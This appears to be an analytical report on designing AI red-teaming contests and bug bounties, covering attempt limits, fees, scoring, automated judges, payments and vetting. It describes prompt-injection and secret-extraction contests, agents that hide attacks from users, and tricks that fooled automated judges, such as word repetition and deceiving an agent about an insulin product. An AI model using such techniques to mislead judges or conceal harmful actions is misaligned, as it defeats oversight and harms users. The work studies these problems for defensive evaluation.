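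The Microsoft rules allowed each team of up to five people one entry per minute, or more than 60,000 entries over the six weeks originally planned. Microsoft received 370,724 submissions from 224 teams, an average of about 1,655 per team and less than 3% of that allowance. The limit probably slowed some teams during busy hours, but it hardly restricted the total number of entries the average team could make.

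Teams lost no points for failed entries. The first team to solve a level earned 40,000 points, and each later team earned 5% less than the one before, down to a minimum of 30,000. Every team's score for that level then fell by 15% for each team that solved it. A level that ten teams had solved was worth about a fifth of its original value.

The winner, who competed alone and solved 36 levels, said that building prompts up in small steps worked better than starting with large, complex ones. This takes many attempts, especially because participants couldn't see the assistant's replies and received only yes-or-no answers to a few questions, such as whether the assistant had read the email or called a tool. A tight cap on total attempts would have penalised this method, and such a cap does more harm when participants learn so little from each failure.

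Limits also tempt people to open extra accounts. Microsoft said it would void the entries of anyone who did so. In a 2022 contest on finding hidden backdoors in AI models, the hosting platform limited submissions per person, which gave larger teams more tries. The organisers first accepted this, but they changed their policy after a participant asked about it and decided to count only the first five submissions from each team (zhentingwang and mmazeika, 2022, *Trojan Detection Challenge*).

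Microsoft's rules prohibited "any automated system", although Microsoft also offered an interface for submitting by program, with example code. A cautious participant could have concluded that scripts were forbidden while a rival used them. An organiser that provides such an interface should say exactly which kinds of automation it allows.

### Letting people practise before they submit

A cap on judged submissions limits the work of judging while letting people explore freely. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest in which more than 2,800 participants tried to make models output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. They could test prompts in a playground without affecting their score, and make up to 500 submissions a day.

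| | Prompts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | 560,161 | 7.7% |
| Submissions | 41,596 | 83.2% |

Most people evidently submitted only prompts that had already worked. The cap on submissions probably affected very few of them, because each submission could contain ten prompts. One team using its full allowance could have sent all 41,596 prompts in nine days.

In the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants also saw the agent's response before asking for a judgement, but only about 13% of their 67,634 submissions succeeded. Part of the difference from HackAPrompt is that its participants could easily see whether the model had produced the right phrase. In most of Gray Swan's scenarios, another AI model also had to decide whether the agent's final reply concealed the attack, which is harder for a participant to predict.

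A participant whose submissions succeed 83% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one break in two submissions. At a 13% success rate, the chance is only about 75% even with ten submissions. An organiser that wants a tight cap should therefore give participants a way to check their work before submitting. Otherwise, the cap will mostly penalise them for misjudging what the judge will accept.

According to meganomaly (2026), in *Feedback on Final Evaluation*, the *African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge*, which had 307 active participants, didn't need a strict cap because it scored only each entrant's two best submissions. This removes the reward for volume. However, entrants could put several attacks into one submission, so the rule didn't limit how many attacks the judges might have to read.

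### Free practice, then a price for each try

The 2024 contest at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning, combined free practice with a penalty for attempts in the scored stage (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*). Teams first built defences to stop a model from revealing a six-character secret in its instructions. Other teams then tried to extract the secrets protected by the 44 defences the organisers accepted.

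Attackers could practise on every defence with random secrets, subject to the server's rate limits. In the scored stage the secret stayed the same, and a team that extracted it earned

max(0, 1050 − 50 × number of chats)

before bonuses for speed and a reduction for defences that other teams had also broken. After 21 chats the base score was zero. Teams also had only ten guesses at each secret.

The formula rewards reliable attacks. An attack that reveals the secret in 50% of chats earns an average of 950 points, one that works in 10% earns about 605, and one that works in 1% earns about 99. A team that raises its success rate from 10% to 50% during practice gains about 345 points per defence, with no penalty for failed attempts along the way.

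Debenedetti and colleagues report that some teams found a way to confirm a guess without using a scored one, because certain defences responded differently when a message contained the real secret. Organisers who limit one source of feedback should check whether participants can get the same feedback elsewhere.

The unit that organisers charge for also affects the form of the attacks. SaTML charged per chat, so a long conversation counted the same as a single question. Charging per message would penalise longer conversations, which could discourage effective attacks, since 15% of successful chats at SaTML used at least four attacker messages, compared with about 6% of unsuccessful ones. These figures show that longer conversations can be useful, but they don't show that the scoring rule encouraged them, because most of these chats may have come from the practice stage.

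### Making players pay: Freysa and King Arthur

Freysa, a game that charged players for each message, had 482 messages and a pot of about $45,000. If players' fees alone had filled the pot, each message would have contributed about $93 on average.

The organiser of a game that charges per message can raise the fee with each message and add most of each fee to the prize pot. For example, the fee could start at $10 and rise by 0.8% per message, with 70% going to the pot.

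| Messages already sent | Next fee | Pot | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $11 | $73 | 15% |
| 100 | $22 | $1,070 | 2.1% |
| 300 | $109 | $8,680 | 1.3% |
| 481 | $462 | $39,500 | 1.2% |

Early players get very poor odds, so anyone with a good idea has reason to wait while others build up the pot. After a few hundred messages, the odds barely improve further, and a single attempt costs hundreds of dollars. Only people who can afford to lose that much will then play, and they will want to prepare carefully.

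Participants who are charged for each message can prepare by testing their ideas on other models or on a copy of the agent. This saves them money, but the organiser never sees those failed attempts. A developer that runs a contest partly to learn what doesn't work would lose much of that information by charging for each message.

Stormrae's contest, a game called King Arthur, also charged players, and the company put 70% of credit purchases into the prize pool. If these purchases funded the entire $28,000 payout, players spent about $40,000, or 62 cents for each of the 64,526 prompts Stormrae counted. The actual price could have been quite different if Stormrae added its own money to the pool or gave players free credits.

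If players' fees are the only source of prize money, players as a group get back at most 70 cents for every dollar they spend. A player can expect to make money only if their chance of winning per message is at least 1.43 times the average. The fee therefore attracts people who are better than average, people who wrongly believe they are, and people who play for fun.

### Why 4 attempts and 900 attempts are hard to compare

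King Arthur's players, who were charged a fee, made about four attempts each, compared with about 900 and 585 per player in two Gray Swan contests where attempts were free. The fee may not explain the whole difference, because the Gray Swan contests also had hundreds of targets.

| Contest | Limit or price | Attempts per participant | Targets | Attempts per participant per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
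| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Free | about 900 | up to 968 | 0.9 |
| Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | Free | 585 | up to 533 | 1.1 |
| LLMail-Inject | One a minute per team | 597 | 40 | 15 |
| HackAPrompt | Unscored practice, 500 submissions a day | about 215 | 10 | 21 |
| SaTML 2024 | Unscored practice, $20 credit per team | 2,109 per team | 44 | 48 per team |
| King Arthur | Fee | 4.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
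| Freysa | Fee | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

A target is a combination of model and behaviour in Gray Swan, a level in LLMail-Inject, a challenge in HackAPrompt and a defence in SaTML. The SaTML figure covers the 65 teams that attacked.

Gray Swan's averages are lower than King Arthur's when divided by the number of targets. This overcorrects, because few people attacked every target. Each model in the indirect-injection contest attracted roughly 145 people, who made an average of about 144 attempts each on that model, or 3.5 per scenario if they tried all 41. They probably skipped some scenarios and made more attempts on the rest. Even so, much of the apparent gap between 585 attempts and four seems to come from the number of targets.

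SaTML is a better comparison in one respect, because its data show which team attacked which defence. A team had about 116 chats with each defence it attacked. This suggests that people will try a single target far more than four times when practice is free, but these were research teams, and some probably automated their attacks.

Several other differences could also explain King Arthur's low number of attempts per person:

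- Its agent may have been harder to break, which would lead people to give up sooner.
- Its participants may have been less skilled or just curious. Some could also have used several accounts, which would lower the average per account.
- Gray Swan paid for thousands of breaks, while King Arthur paid only five winners.
- A King Arthur prompt may have been one message in a conversation, while a Gray Swan attempt was a complete test of an attack.

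The totals come from a press release for a company that was promoting its next game. They show that a fee doesn't prevent a large crowd from taking part, but not how many people stopped because of the price or how much it reduced each person's effort. Stormrae could have measured this by offering free credits to randomly chosen players and comparing how long they kept trying with how long paying players did.

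### Subtracting tokens from the score

A token penalty lowers the score for longer prompts rather than for more attempts. Schulhoff and colleagues introduced one in HackAPrompt because successful prompts were often very long, and limiting input length was one proposed defence. They multiplied each challenge's difficulty by a constant minus the number of tokens in the prompt, then doubled the score if the prompt worked on ChatGPT.

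The formula gives the constant as 100,000, but the worked example uses 10,000. Cutting a prompt from 1,000 tokens to 100 raises the score by 10% with the smaller constant and by less than 1% with the larger one. Either way, making the attack work on ChatGPT raises the score much more.

Prompt lengths in the playground rose sharply during the contest, then fell towards the deadline. Schulhoff and colleagues think participants found attacks that needed very long inputs, then shortened their prompts to improve their scores. The penalty applied only to final submissions, so it didn't stop participants from exploring long attacks. A charge for every token used during the contest might have stopped them.

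The ChatGPT bonus probably influenced behaviour more than the token penalty did. GPT-3 was the playground's default model but received 55,854 prompts, compared with 276,506 for ChatGPT and 227,801 for FlanT5-XXL, which had its own $2,000 prize. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the bonus and the prize, although some participants also found FlanT5-XXL easier to fool on the early challenges.

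The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* used a steeper token penalty. Participants earned 5,000 points for each success, minus one point for each token in the prompt, so cutting a prompt from 1,000 tokens to 100 raised the score by 22.5%. The organisers argue that the penalty encourages innovation and produces more and better data. But they didn't run a comparison contest without the penalty, so their results can't show whether it had either effect.

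The security company CrowdStrike penalized token use in a game with much larger individual prizes. According to CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), players had to manipulate AI agents through three acts between 31 August and 29 September, with $10,000, $20,000 and $70,000 for the top scorer in each act. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported that players would earn points for each puzzle and lose points for the tokens in their prompts. They could replay every puzzle to improve their approach.

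Because players could replay puzzles, they could first find any solution and then work on a shorter one. Combining the token penalty with a single prize is risky. If several players solve every puzzle in the last act, the number of tokens could decide who wins the $70,000. Those players would have good reason to spend days removing words, although the organiser would learn little from shorter versions of the same attack.

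A person attacking a chatbot directly can often paste in a whole document. A token penalty in a chatbot contest would therefore discourage contestants from finding attacks that real attackers could use, such as those that rely on long fictional settings or many examples.

### Paying for participants' model use

An organiser can also limit spending by giving participants a fixed budget instead of counting their attempts. SaTML gave each of its 163 registered teams $20 in credits, or $3,260 in total. Teams could spend the credits on many short tests or a few long conversations, and students didn't have to pay to take part.

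The US defence research agency DARPA did this on a far larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built AI systems that found and repaired flaws in ordinary software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the seven finalists received $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits, or $945,000 across all seven teams. The final ran for about 143 hours.

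A fixed budget lets teams decide how much to spend on each attempt. Trail of Bits, which finished second, avoided the most expensive reasoning models and gave cheaper ones smaller, well-defined tasks. Another team, Lacrosse, first tried to write repairs with cheap models and moved on to more expensive ones when needed. A cap on the number of model calls would have pushed both teams towards the most powerful model, because every call would have counted the same regardless of its price.

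We can't tell from the ranking which way of spending the money was best. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to how reliably the teams' systems kept running. Equal budgets make a comparison fairer, since no team can win just by buying more computing power, but they don't remove differences in engineering.

DARPA combined this generous budget for exploration with a penalty for inaccurate submissions. A team with 90% accuracy on a challenge lost almost nothing, while a team with 50% accuracy lost 6% of its points and one with 40% lost 13%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the share of correct submissions. DARPA also reduced the value of a submission over time, from full points at the start to half at the deadline.

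Under these rules, all seven teams submitted proofs of new flaws as soon as they had them, because a correct duplicate didn't count as inaccurate. Three teams held back repairs for flaws they suspected but couldn't demonstrate. One waited at least 45 minutes, one until half the time had passed, and one until 30 minutes before the deadline. The penalty evidently made teams more careful about unproven work, but it also delayed some repairs that may have been correct.

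Penalties for inaccuracy also affected the ranking. Theori outscored Trail of Bits before penalties but lost 16.3 points and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Fewer than a third of Theori's submitted repairs were correct.

This multiplier would need adjusting for an AI red-teaming contest. At the 13% success rate of submissions in the indirect-injection contest, a participant would lose about 58% of their points. People would then avoid the most robust models, where they expect to fail most often. Comparing each participant's accuracy with the average for the same target would be better, because it would penalise careless submissions but not the choice of a difficult model.

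### Do fewer attempts lead to more varied attacks?

None of these contests varied the number of free attempts while keeping everything else the same, so we don't know how an attempt limit affects the diversity of attacks. A limit could plausibly increase or reduce it.

People with only a few attempts may think harder about each one. They might study the model, discuss ideas with teammates and skip minor variations. Free attempts don't guarantee variety. The 137,063 chats at SaTML had only 6,402 different openings, where an opening is the first 20 characters of a chat's first message. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that many teams started from a common structure and then varied it.

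The opposing argument is that people with few attempts will copy what already works because they can't spare any for experiments. Suppose a known technique succeeds 5% of the time. There is a 5% chance that a new idea works half the time and a 95% chance that it never works. The participant earns the same amount for every successful attack and can test the new idea five times before deciding which technique to use for the remaining attempts.

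| Attempts allowed | Expected breaks from copying | Expected breaks from testing the new idea first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

A larger allowance of attempts generally makes exploration more valuable, because someone who discovers a good technique has more attempts left in which to use it. In this example, copying is the better choice with ten attempts and exploring is clearly better with 100, though the exact threshold depends on the invented numbers.

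Payment rules also affect the variety of attacks. If copies of known attacks earn nothing, participants have to look for something new even when they have only one attempt. In its follow-up contest, Microsoft blocked earlier successful attacks, including paraphrases of them. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a contest for finding harmful outputs from image generators, multiplied each participant's score by a measure of how varied their prompts were. Both methods encourage variety more directly than an attempt limit, and the organiser does not have to guess whether people will respond to a limit by thinking or by copying known attacks.

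An experiment could show which response is more common. An organiser would group participants by past results, then randomly assign the members of each group to 10, 100 or 1,000 attempts per target, so that each allowance had a similar share of the strongest participants. Everyone would attack the same targets, with the same prizes per participant. Each allowance would need its own prize pool, because otherwise people with ten attempts would be competing against people with 1,000 and might give up.

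The organiser would have to record every attempt and ask participants to disclose any practice on other models. It should also keep the groups from sharing attacks during the contest, or participants allowed ten attempts could copy a technique found by someone allowed 1,000.

It could then compare equally large random samples of attempts from each group to see whether people with fewer attempts used them more inventively. Counting all the distinct techniques in each group would show whether any extra inventiveness made up for the smaller number of attempts. If limits make people think, those with ten attempts should take longer between attempts and use more distinct techniques per hundred attempts. If they respond by copying instead, more of their attacks should match templates that were public before the contest.

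A limit on attempts could make experts think harder and beginners copy more, so the organiser should report results separately for people who have broken a model before and people who haven't. It should also test a fourth group with ten attempts and no pay for known techniques, since a limit that encourages copying when known techniques are paid might encourage new ideas when they aren't.

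## Judging reports and paying for them

Bounties and contests can judge and pay for reports in three ways. Staff can read each report and decide. An automated judge can decide, with staff hearing appeals. Or software can hold the prize money and release it as soon as an attack succeeds, as in Freysa.

| | Human triage | Automated judge with human appeal | Program that releases the money |
|---|---|---|---|
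| Speed | Days or longer | Seconds for a verdict, longer for an appeal | Verdict and payment at once |
| Main cost | Staff time for every report | Model use, plus staff time for appeals | Building and securing the program |
| Typical error | Rejecting a valid but unusual report | Accepting a submission that fits the wording of the rules but does no harm | Paying for anything that triggers the release, including a flaw in the program |

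### From arrival to payment

In human triage, a member of staff checks every report and approves the payment. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 submissions would take 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. People can recognise a kind of harm that the rules don't cover, but they can also apply the rules too rigidly. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. Triagers acknowledged the reports but paid nothing because they wanted proof that the keys could be exploited, which would have required carrying out an attack.

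Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest used an automated judge. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a submission could go through four stages:

1. For some behaviours, a program checked whether the agent had called a particular tool or produced particular content.
2. For others, three language models read the whole conversation and the success criteria, and the majority decided. Some behaviours used both methods.
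3. A participant whose submission failed could appeal to a stronger reasoning model, a limited number of times per day.
4. If that failed too, the participant could ask for a person at the UK AI Security Institute to decide.

Most submissions therefore needed no human review. The vote among three models reduces random mistakes. If each model wrongly accepts 10% of failed attacks, independently of the others, the majority accepts only 2.8%. But language models tend to share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may well fool all three.

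The third system needs almost no judging because the forbidden action is the payment itself. If a player talks the agent into sending the money, the attack has worked. Most of what developers worry about can't be checked this way. A bank transfer doesn't show whether a model's answer about biology is accurate, so a program would need a judge to decide when it should pay, and it would repeat the judge's mistakes. If the payment were final, nobody could correct them.

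### Attacking the judge

Participants in Anthropic's first bounty earned points by exploiting its grading rubric, and the 2025 contest had the same problem. When its organisers read a sample of accepted submissions, they found some that passed the automated judges but broke the success criteria. They give three examples:

- One behaviour required the agent to write in French, which its instructions prohibited. A participant had it repeat a single word that French and English share until the text was long enough to pass.
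- Another required the agent to overcharge for insulin knowingly. A participant convinced it that the product was stronger than usual, so the agent believed the price was legitimate.
- Some participants supplied the forbidden content themselves in disguised form, and the agent merely gave it back.

None of these participants needed to defeat the model's safeguards in the way the organisers intended. The insulin example is the least clear-cut, because a real fraudster wouldn't care whether the agent knew it was overcharging. But the organisers wanted to measure deliberate violations, and the agent didn't overcharge deliberately.

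They later added rules against the second and third tricks to the instructions for the stricter judge that selected attacks for their benchmark. That judge had to reject conversations in which the user had supplied the content, even in code or another language, or had deceived the agent about a relevant fact. It also had to give unclear cases low scores. The organisers recommend using stronger judge models and testing more before a contest, with examples of submissions that technically pass but violate the spirit of the rules. An organiser could also pay people to attack the judge before the contest opens, when a false acceptance does no harm.

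Dziemian and colleagues used two judges in the later contest on indirect prompt injection. A "tool judge", an ordinary program, checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, such as running a particular command. A "prompt judge", a language model, then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, always including whether the reply hid the attack from the user. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge.

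This design is harder to cheat because a persuasive reply can't make up for an action that never happened. The organisers also removed the attacker's text from the transcript before the prompt judge saw it, so participants couldn't address the judge directly. They could still address it indirectly by dictating wording for the agent's reply, which the prompt judge grades, and they dictated wording in 28,764 attempts. It would be wrong to prohibit this, because a real attacker might do the same to deceive the user.

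Hiding the attacker's text also prevents the judge from checking whether the attacker supplied the forbidden content, as some participants did in 2025. This matters less when the harm is an action than when it is a piece of writing.

The prompt judge passed a reply only if every criterion scored above 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose this threshold from experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data. Their example rubrics label scores of 7 and 8 as a success, so it's unclear whether a 7 should pass, and a participant who gets one could reasonably appeal.

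The second judge had a large effect on the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also satisfied the prompt judge, which gives the published success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions satisfied the prompt judge, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by the published measure, but only about eight times as vulnerable if all harmful actions are counted. The harm to a user may be much the same whether or not the agent admits to deleting their files.

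Dziemian and colleagues judged each attack only once because there were so many submissions, and they acknowledge that this can be unreliable. When they reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Even with perfect judging, a participant could therefore earn money for an attack that succeeded by chance.

### The price of a wrong acceptance

Suppose participants send in 1,000 submissions, of which 50 are genuine breaks. The judge accepts 90% of the genuine ones and 2% of the others. The organizers then pay for 45 genuine breaks and 19 false ones, so about 30% of the payments are wasted, even though the judge is wrong about only 24 submissions.

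The waste depends heavily on how many submissions are genuine. The table keeps the judge the same and changes only that number.

| Genuine breaks | Genuine ones accepted | False ones accepted | Share of payments wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 16 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 69% |

A judge that works well on a weak model can therefore be useless on a robust one. It will also make the robust model look worse than it is. In the last row, 1% of submissions are genuine breaks, but the judge marks 2.9% as breaks.

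Suppose each payment is $100 and a human review takes 20 minutes and costs $15. Reviewing only the 64 accepted submissions costs $960. If the reviewer catches every false one, this saves $1,900 in payments, for a net gain of $940. The review takes 21 hours, compared with 333 hours to review every submission.

With these error rates, reviewing accepted submissions saves more than it costs once a payment exceeds about $50. A review would cost more than five times the 2025 contest's average payment of $2.80 per break. For a universal jailbreak that earns $25,000, avoiding one false payment would save enough to fund more than 1,600 reviews. An organiser of a contest with small payments may still want to review a sample, because false breaks also distort the success rate and end up in the data that developers use to train new filters.

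Reviewing accepted submissions can't find the five genuine breaks that the judge rejected, so the participants who submitted them have to appeal. If all five do, along with a tenth of the 931 people whose submissions really did fail, staff have to read 98 appeals to find five breaks, at a cost of almost $300 per break. This explains why Gray Swan limited the number of appeals and had a stronger model review them first.

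The 2% error rate is also unlikely to stay at 2%, because it applies when people are trying to break the model rather than fool the judge. Anyone who finds a submission that the judge always wrongly accepts can reuse it on other targets. Forty such copies would raise the number of false payments in the example from 19 to 59, which would be more than half of all payments. If payments are instant and final, the organiser will discover the problem only after losing the money.

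A short delay before payment makes false submissions much less attractive. The organiser can show verdicts immediately, hold the money until the end of the week and check a few accepted submissions from each participant. If half of a participant's accepted submissions are false, checking five at random will reveal at least one false submission 97% of the time. The rules should state in advance that finding one will lead to a review of the rest.

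### How fast the money should come

Participants probably benefit more from a fast verdict than from a fast payment, because the verdict tells them whether to refine an attack or abandon it. In its 2025 contest, Gray Swan gave instant verdicts but asked participants to wait for final confirmation of each wave's prizes. Its small DEF CON contest also gave instant verdicts, but human judges considered appeals only after the event closed. Participants whose submissions the automated judge had wrongly rejected therefore couldn't find out in time to build on them.

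None of these contests paid some participants faster than others, so they can't show whether instant payment attracts more people or better attacks.

A delay in payment is unlikely to matter much to participants who are merely impatient. If someone values money a year from now 20% less than money today, a three-month delay reduces the value of a $5,000 reward by roughly $250. A 10% chance that the developer will refuse to pay reduces its expected value by $500. Participants should therefore care more about whether they will be paid than about how quickly, unless they need the money soon. The method of payment can also matter more than its speed. Gray Swan paid its DEF CON prizes through the payment company Stripe and had to make separate arrangements for winners in countries where Stripe wasn't available.

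An organiser that wants some of the appeal of instant payment could pay 20% when the automated judge accepts a submission and the rest after a person has checked it. In the worked example, the organiser would lose $380 to false acceptances instead of $1,900. It could offer the early payment to a random half of participants to learn whether faster payment has any effect.

### How invalid reports ended curl's bounty

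curl, a widely used open-source program for downloading files, opened its bounty in April 2019. At one point, according to *curl bug-bounty stats*, it had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, or 15.4%. It had paid out $84,260, typically about $500 for a low-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one.

That comes to about $177 per report, counting the invalid ones, which is modest pay for someone who spends a day on a report. But a language model can write one in a minute, and even if only 1% of its reports are valid, each report earns about $12 on average, given curl's average award of $1,220.

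The main problem for curl was the time its small security team spent on reports, not the reward money. A sponsor, the Internet Bug Bounty, had been paying the awards for years, and curl received an additional 20% of the value of each one. Report quality began to decline in the second half of 2024 and fell faster in 2025, as the team received more and more worthless machine-written reports, often called "AI slop". Reports that weren't obviously machine-written got worse too.

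Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. LWN reports that he first required people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but not enough. On the curl mailing list (2025), a contributor suggested considering reports only from people with a positive reputation on HackerOne. The contributor expected this to save a lot of investigation time without reducing submissions much.

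curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. Its developers blamed the incentives it created, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. By then the bounty had found about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000, The Stack reports. It had been productive, and the volunteers still couldn't keep up with it.

The curl project moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. *curl security moves again* (2026) calls the move a mistake and announces a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

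By April, the reports had become much better. When someone asked what curl had done, Stenberg (posting as bagder) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The AI tools improved at about the same time as the rewards ended, so we can't separate the two effects. Stenberg also called the new situation "High-Quality chaos", which suggests that a large number of good reports is hard to handle too.

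Better AI tools were already producing useful bug reports while the bounty was open. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a Swedish news story saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. A ban on machine-written reports would have excluded those too.

A developer that hosts its own model, such as Anthropic, can detect invented reports by retrieving the conversation. curl was less protected because its team had to study each argument about the code before they could dismiss it. Anthropic's staff are more likely to be overwhelmed by genuine conversations that contain nothing new or harmful, and they have to judge whether an answer is dangerous even when they have a record of the conversation.

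### Arguments over severity and duplicates

When rewards rise with severity, reporters have good reason to exaggerate it. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes Stenberg's complaint that reporters twist whatever they find into a critical vulnerability and go to extreme lengths to argue for it. At curl's prices, persuading the team to raise a flaw from low to medium severity was worth about $2,000. Even with a 10% chance of success, somebody who values their time at $30 an hour could justify almost seven hours of arguing. The team earns nothing for the time it spends answering.

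Duplicates cause a different kind of dispute, because the person who loses has usually done real work. Oyama and colleagues cite a study of a bounty platform that many more researchers joined during the Covid-19 pandemic. Valid duplicates increased disproportionately, so the expected reward for good work fell. The second finder also has to trust the company that an earlier report exists. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of each report when it arrives. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but the company could later use it to prove that it hadn't invented the earlier report or changed its date.

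Appeals make it even harder to decide who was first. Suppose an automated judge wrongly rejects one participant's submission on Monday and accepts a rival's on Tuesday. If the first participant wins an appeal on Friday, they should get the $300 prize for the first break. Gray Swan used the original submission time in such cases, which is why it asked participants to wait for confirmation. A program that had already paid the rival would have to pay twice or let the rival keep the prize.

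### Getting people to check their own reports

Companies receive many invalid reports because the person who writes a report can often check it more cheaply than the company can, but the company bears most of the cost when nobody does. In 2016, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags modelled the validation of reports and the cost of processing them. Oyama and colleagues describe that work as the closest earlier attempt to put a price on handling reports.

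Suppose a hunter has a machine-written report with a 5% chance of being right, the reward is $1,220, and checking the report properly costs $50 in time. Sending it unchecked earns $61 on average, while checking it first and sending it only if it is right earns $11 on average after the cost of checking. The hunter will therefore send it unchecked, and the company will have to check it.

Checking a report before submitting it becomes the better choice if the hunter has to put down a deposit of about $53 and loses it when the report is invalid. The reward could stay the same, and an honest hunter who checks carefully would rarely lose the deposit. Lowering the reward instead would make submitting less attractive with or without checking, and checking would stop being worthwhile first.

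Platforms and individual bounty programs have introduced several such rules, most since 2025. The first two columns of the table come from Oyama and colleagues.

| Rule | Where | Whom it is likely to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| A working demonstration of every bug | GitHub | People who can't demonstrate a flaw without attacking someone |
| One report per 24 hours until the first paid one | Immunefi | Newcomers with several findings |
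| A deposit for each submission | Cantina | People with little money or no bank account |
| Limits that depend on past accuracy | Code4rena | Newcomers and people who take risks |
| No payout below a minimum number and share of valid reports | Sherlock | Newcomers and occasional participants |
| No reports at all without a track record | Node.js | All newcomers |

Cantina refunds the deposit when it rejects a report made in good faith, and keeps it only for spam and low-effort AI reports. This is easier on beginners, but it gives people less reason to check their reports, since they lose no money on an honest mistake. After its queue grew by 334% in three weeks, Bugcrowd announced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. Bans mostly spare honest newcomers, but a banned person can open another account, as curl discovered.

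Excluding newcomers can lose good reports. A rule like the one Node.js adopted would have required the productive newcomers who appeared after Google raised its rewards to build a reputation elsewhere first. Immunefi's limit seems much better in this respect, because it delays a newcomer's second report by only a day but stops anyone from sending 500 in an afternoon.

Oyama and colleagues calculate when such rules benefit the company that runs the bounty. In their model, researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. A rule that makes participation more burdensome drives some researchers away but doesn't affect attackers, who never submit reports. The company saves on triage and rewards, but attackers find more of the flaws first.

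In the main example, a rule reduces the number of expert researchers from about 26 to nine. This raises the company's total costs by 9% if triage costs nothing, but lowers them if triage is expensive enough. The triage cost above which the rule saves money is about seven times higher when a breach costs ten times as much, so the rule is harder to justify for companies that would lose a lot from a breach. The remaining researchers win more often because they have fewer rivals, so a platform that looks only at their success could easily conclude that the rule is working, even when it raises the company's costs.

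The model leaves out low-quality reports, a serious limitation because the rules exist to stop them. It also assumes that the company keeps its reward fixed. When the company can adjust the reward, the rule never helps in the main example, because paying less is a cheaper way to reduce the number of researchers. The numbers are illustrative, so a particular company can't use them to decide what to do.

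However, a company can use the analysis to test a rule against its own records. The rule has certainly helped if it saved more than the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the cost of a breach. Suppose a rule saves a company $30,000 a year in triage and rewards, but the company receives two fewer valid severe reports. The rule is worthwhile if a breach would cost less than $15,000. A dangerous jailbreak could do far more harm than that, and then the savings alone wouldn't show whether the rule had helped.

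Deposits on ordinary submissions would work badly in AI contests, because participants need to fail often to learn. It would make more sense to require deposits for appeals to a human judge. If a break is worth $100 and an unsuccessful appeal loses a $15 deposit, appealing is worthwhile only for people who think they have at least a 13% chance of winning. People with a strong case would still appeal, and the organiser could let newcomers make their first few appeals without a deposit.

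## Deciding who may take part: open entry, vetting, secrecy and automated attackers

Gray Swan runs both public and private red-teaming contests. Anyone can register for the public Arena, where every model has its safeguards on. According to Kahn, the company also runs private arenas for AI developers, sometimes with models without safeguards, and admits only vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements.

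Open entry makes it more likely that somebody will try an approach the developer hadn't thought of, but it brings in many weak reports. Vetting reduces weak reports and limits how many people see dangerous material, but it makes the group of entrants smaller and probably more uniform.

### What vetting protects

Applicants to OpenAI's biology bounty need an existing ChatGPT account and must give their name, affiliation and experience. Those accepted then sign a non-disclosure agreement. These requirements can only protect information that OpenAI gives to participants but not to the public, presumably the details of its biosafety challenge. Other people can still attack GPT-5.6 because it has already been released.

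Vetting matters more when participants receive an unguarded model, a grading rubric that lists what a dangerous answer should contain, or a promise that the developer won't ban their accounts. If anyone could get that promise by filling in a form, a person with bad intentions could register and search for jailbreaks without risking a ban.

A smaller group is safer even if the screening is poor. If one person in 5,000 would misuse what they learn, a group of 15,000 would include three such people on average, while a random group of 400 would have about an 8% chance of including any.

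The main drawback of vetting is harder to see, because it can put capable people off applying at all. In Anthropic's first bounty, 183 of the 800 applicants became active participants, but nobody knows how many capable people saw the application form and gave up. The Melbourne lawyer who came first in Gray Swan's original Arena might not have looked promising on a form that asks about experience.

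Personal connections may also have too much influence on who gets access. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's access programmes. Some applicants without connections never got a reply. The evidence is informal, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have had too many applications.

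An organiser can avoid much of this by choosing people for their results. Gray Swan uses its public Arena to recruit, inviting top performers to work on real testing engagements. A lawyer with 500 breaks has better evidence of skill than a security engineer with none, but the organiser still has to check who the person is before giving them anything dangerous.

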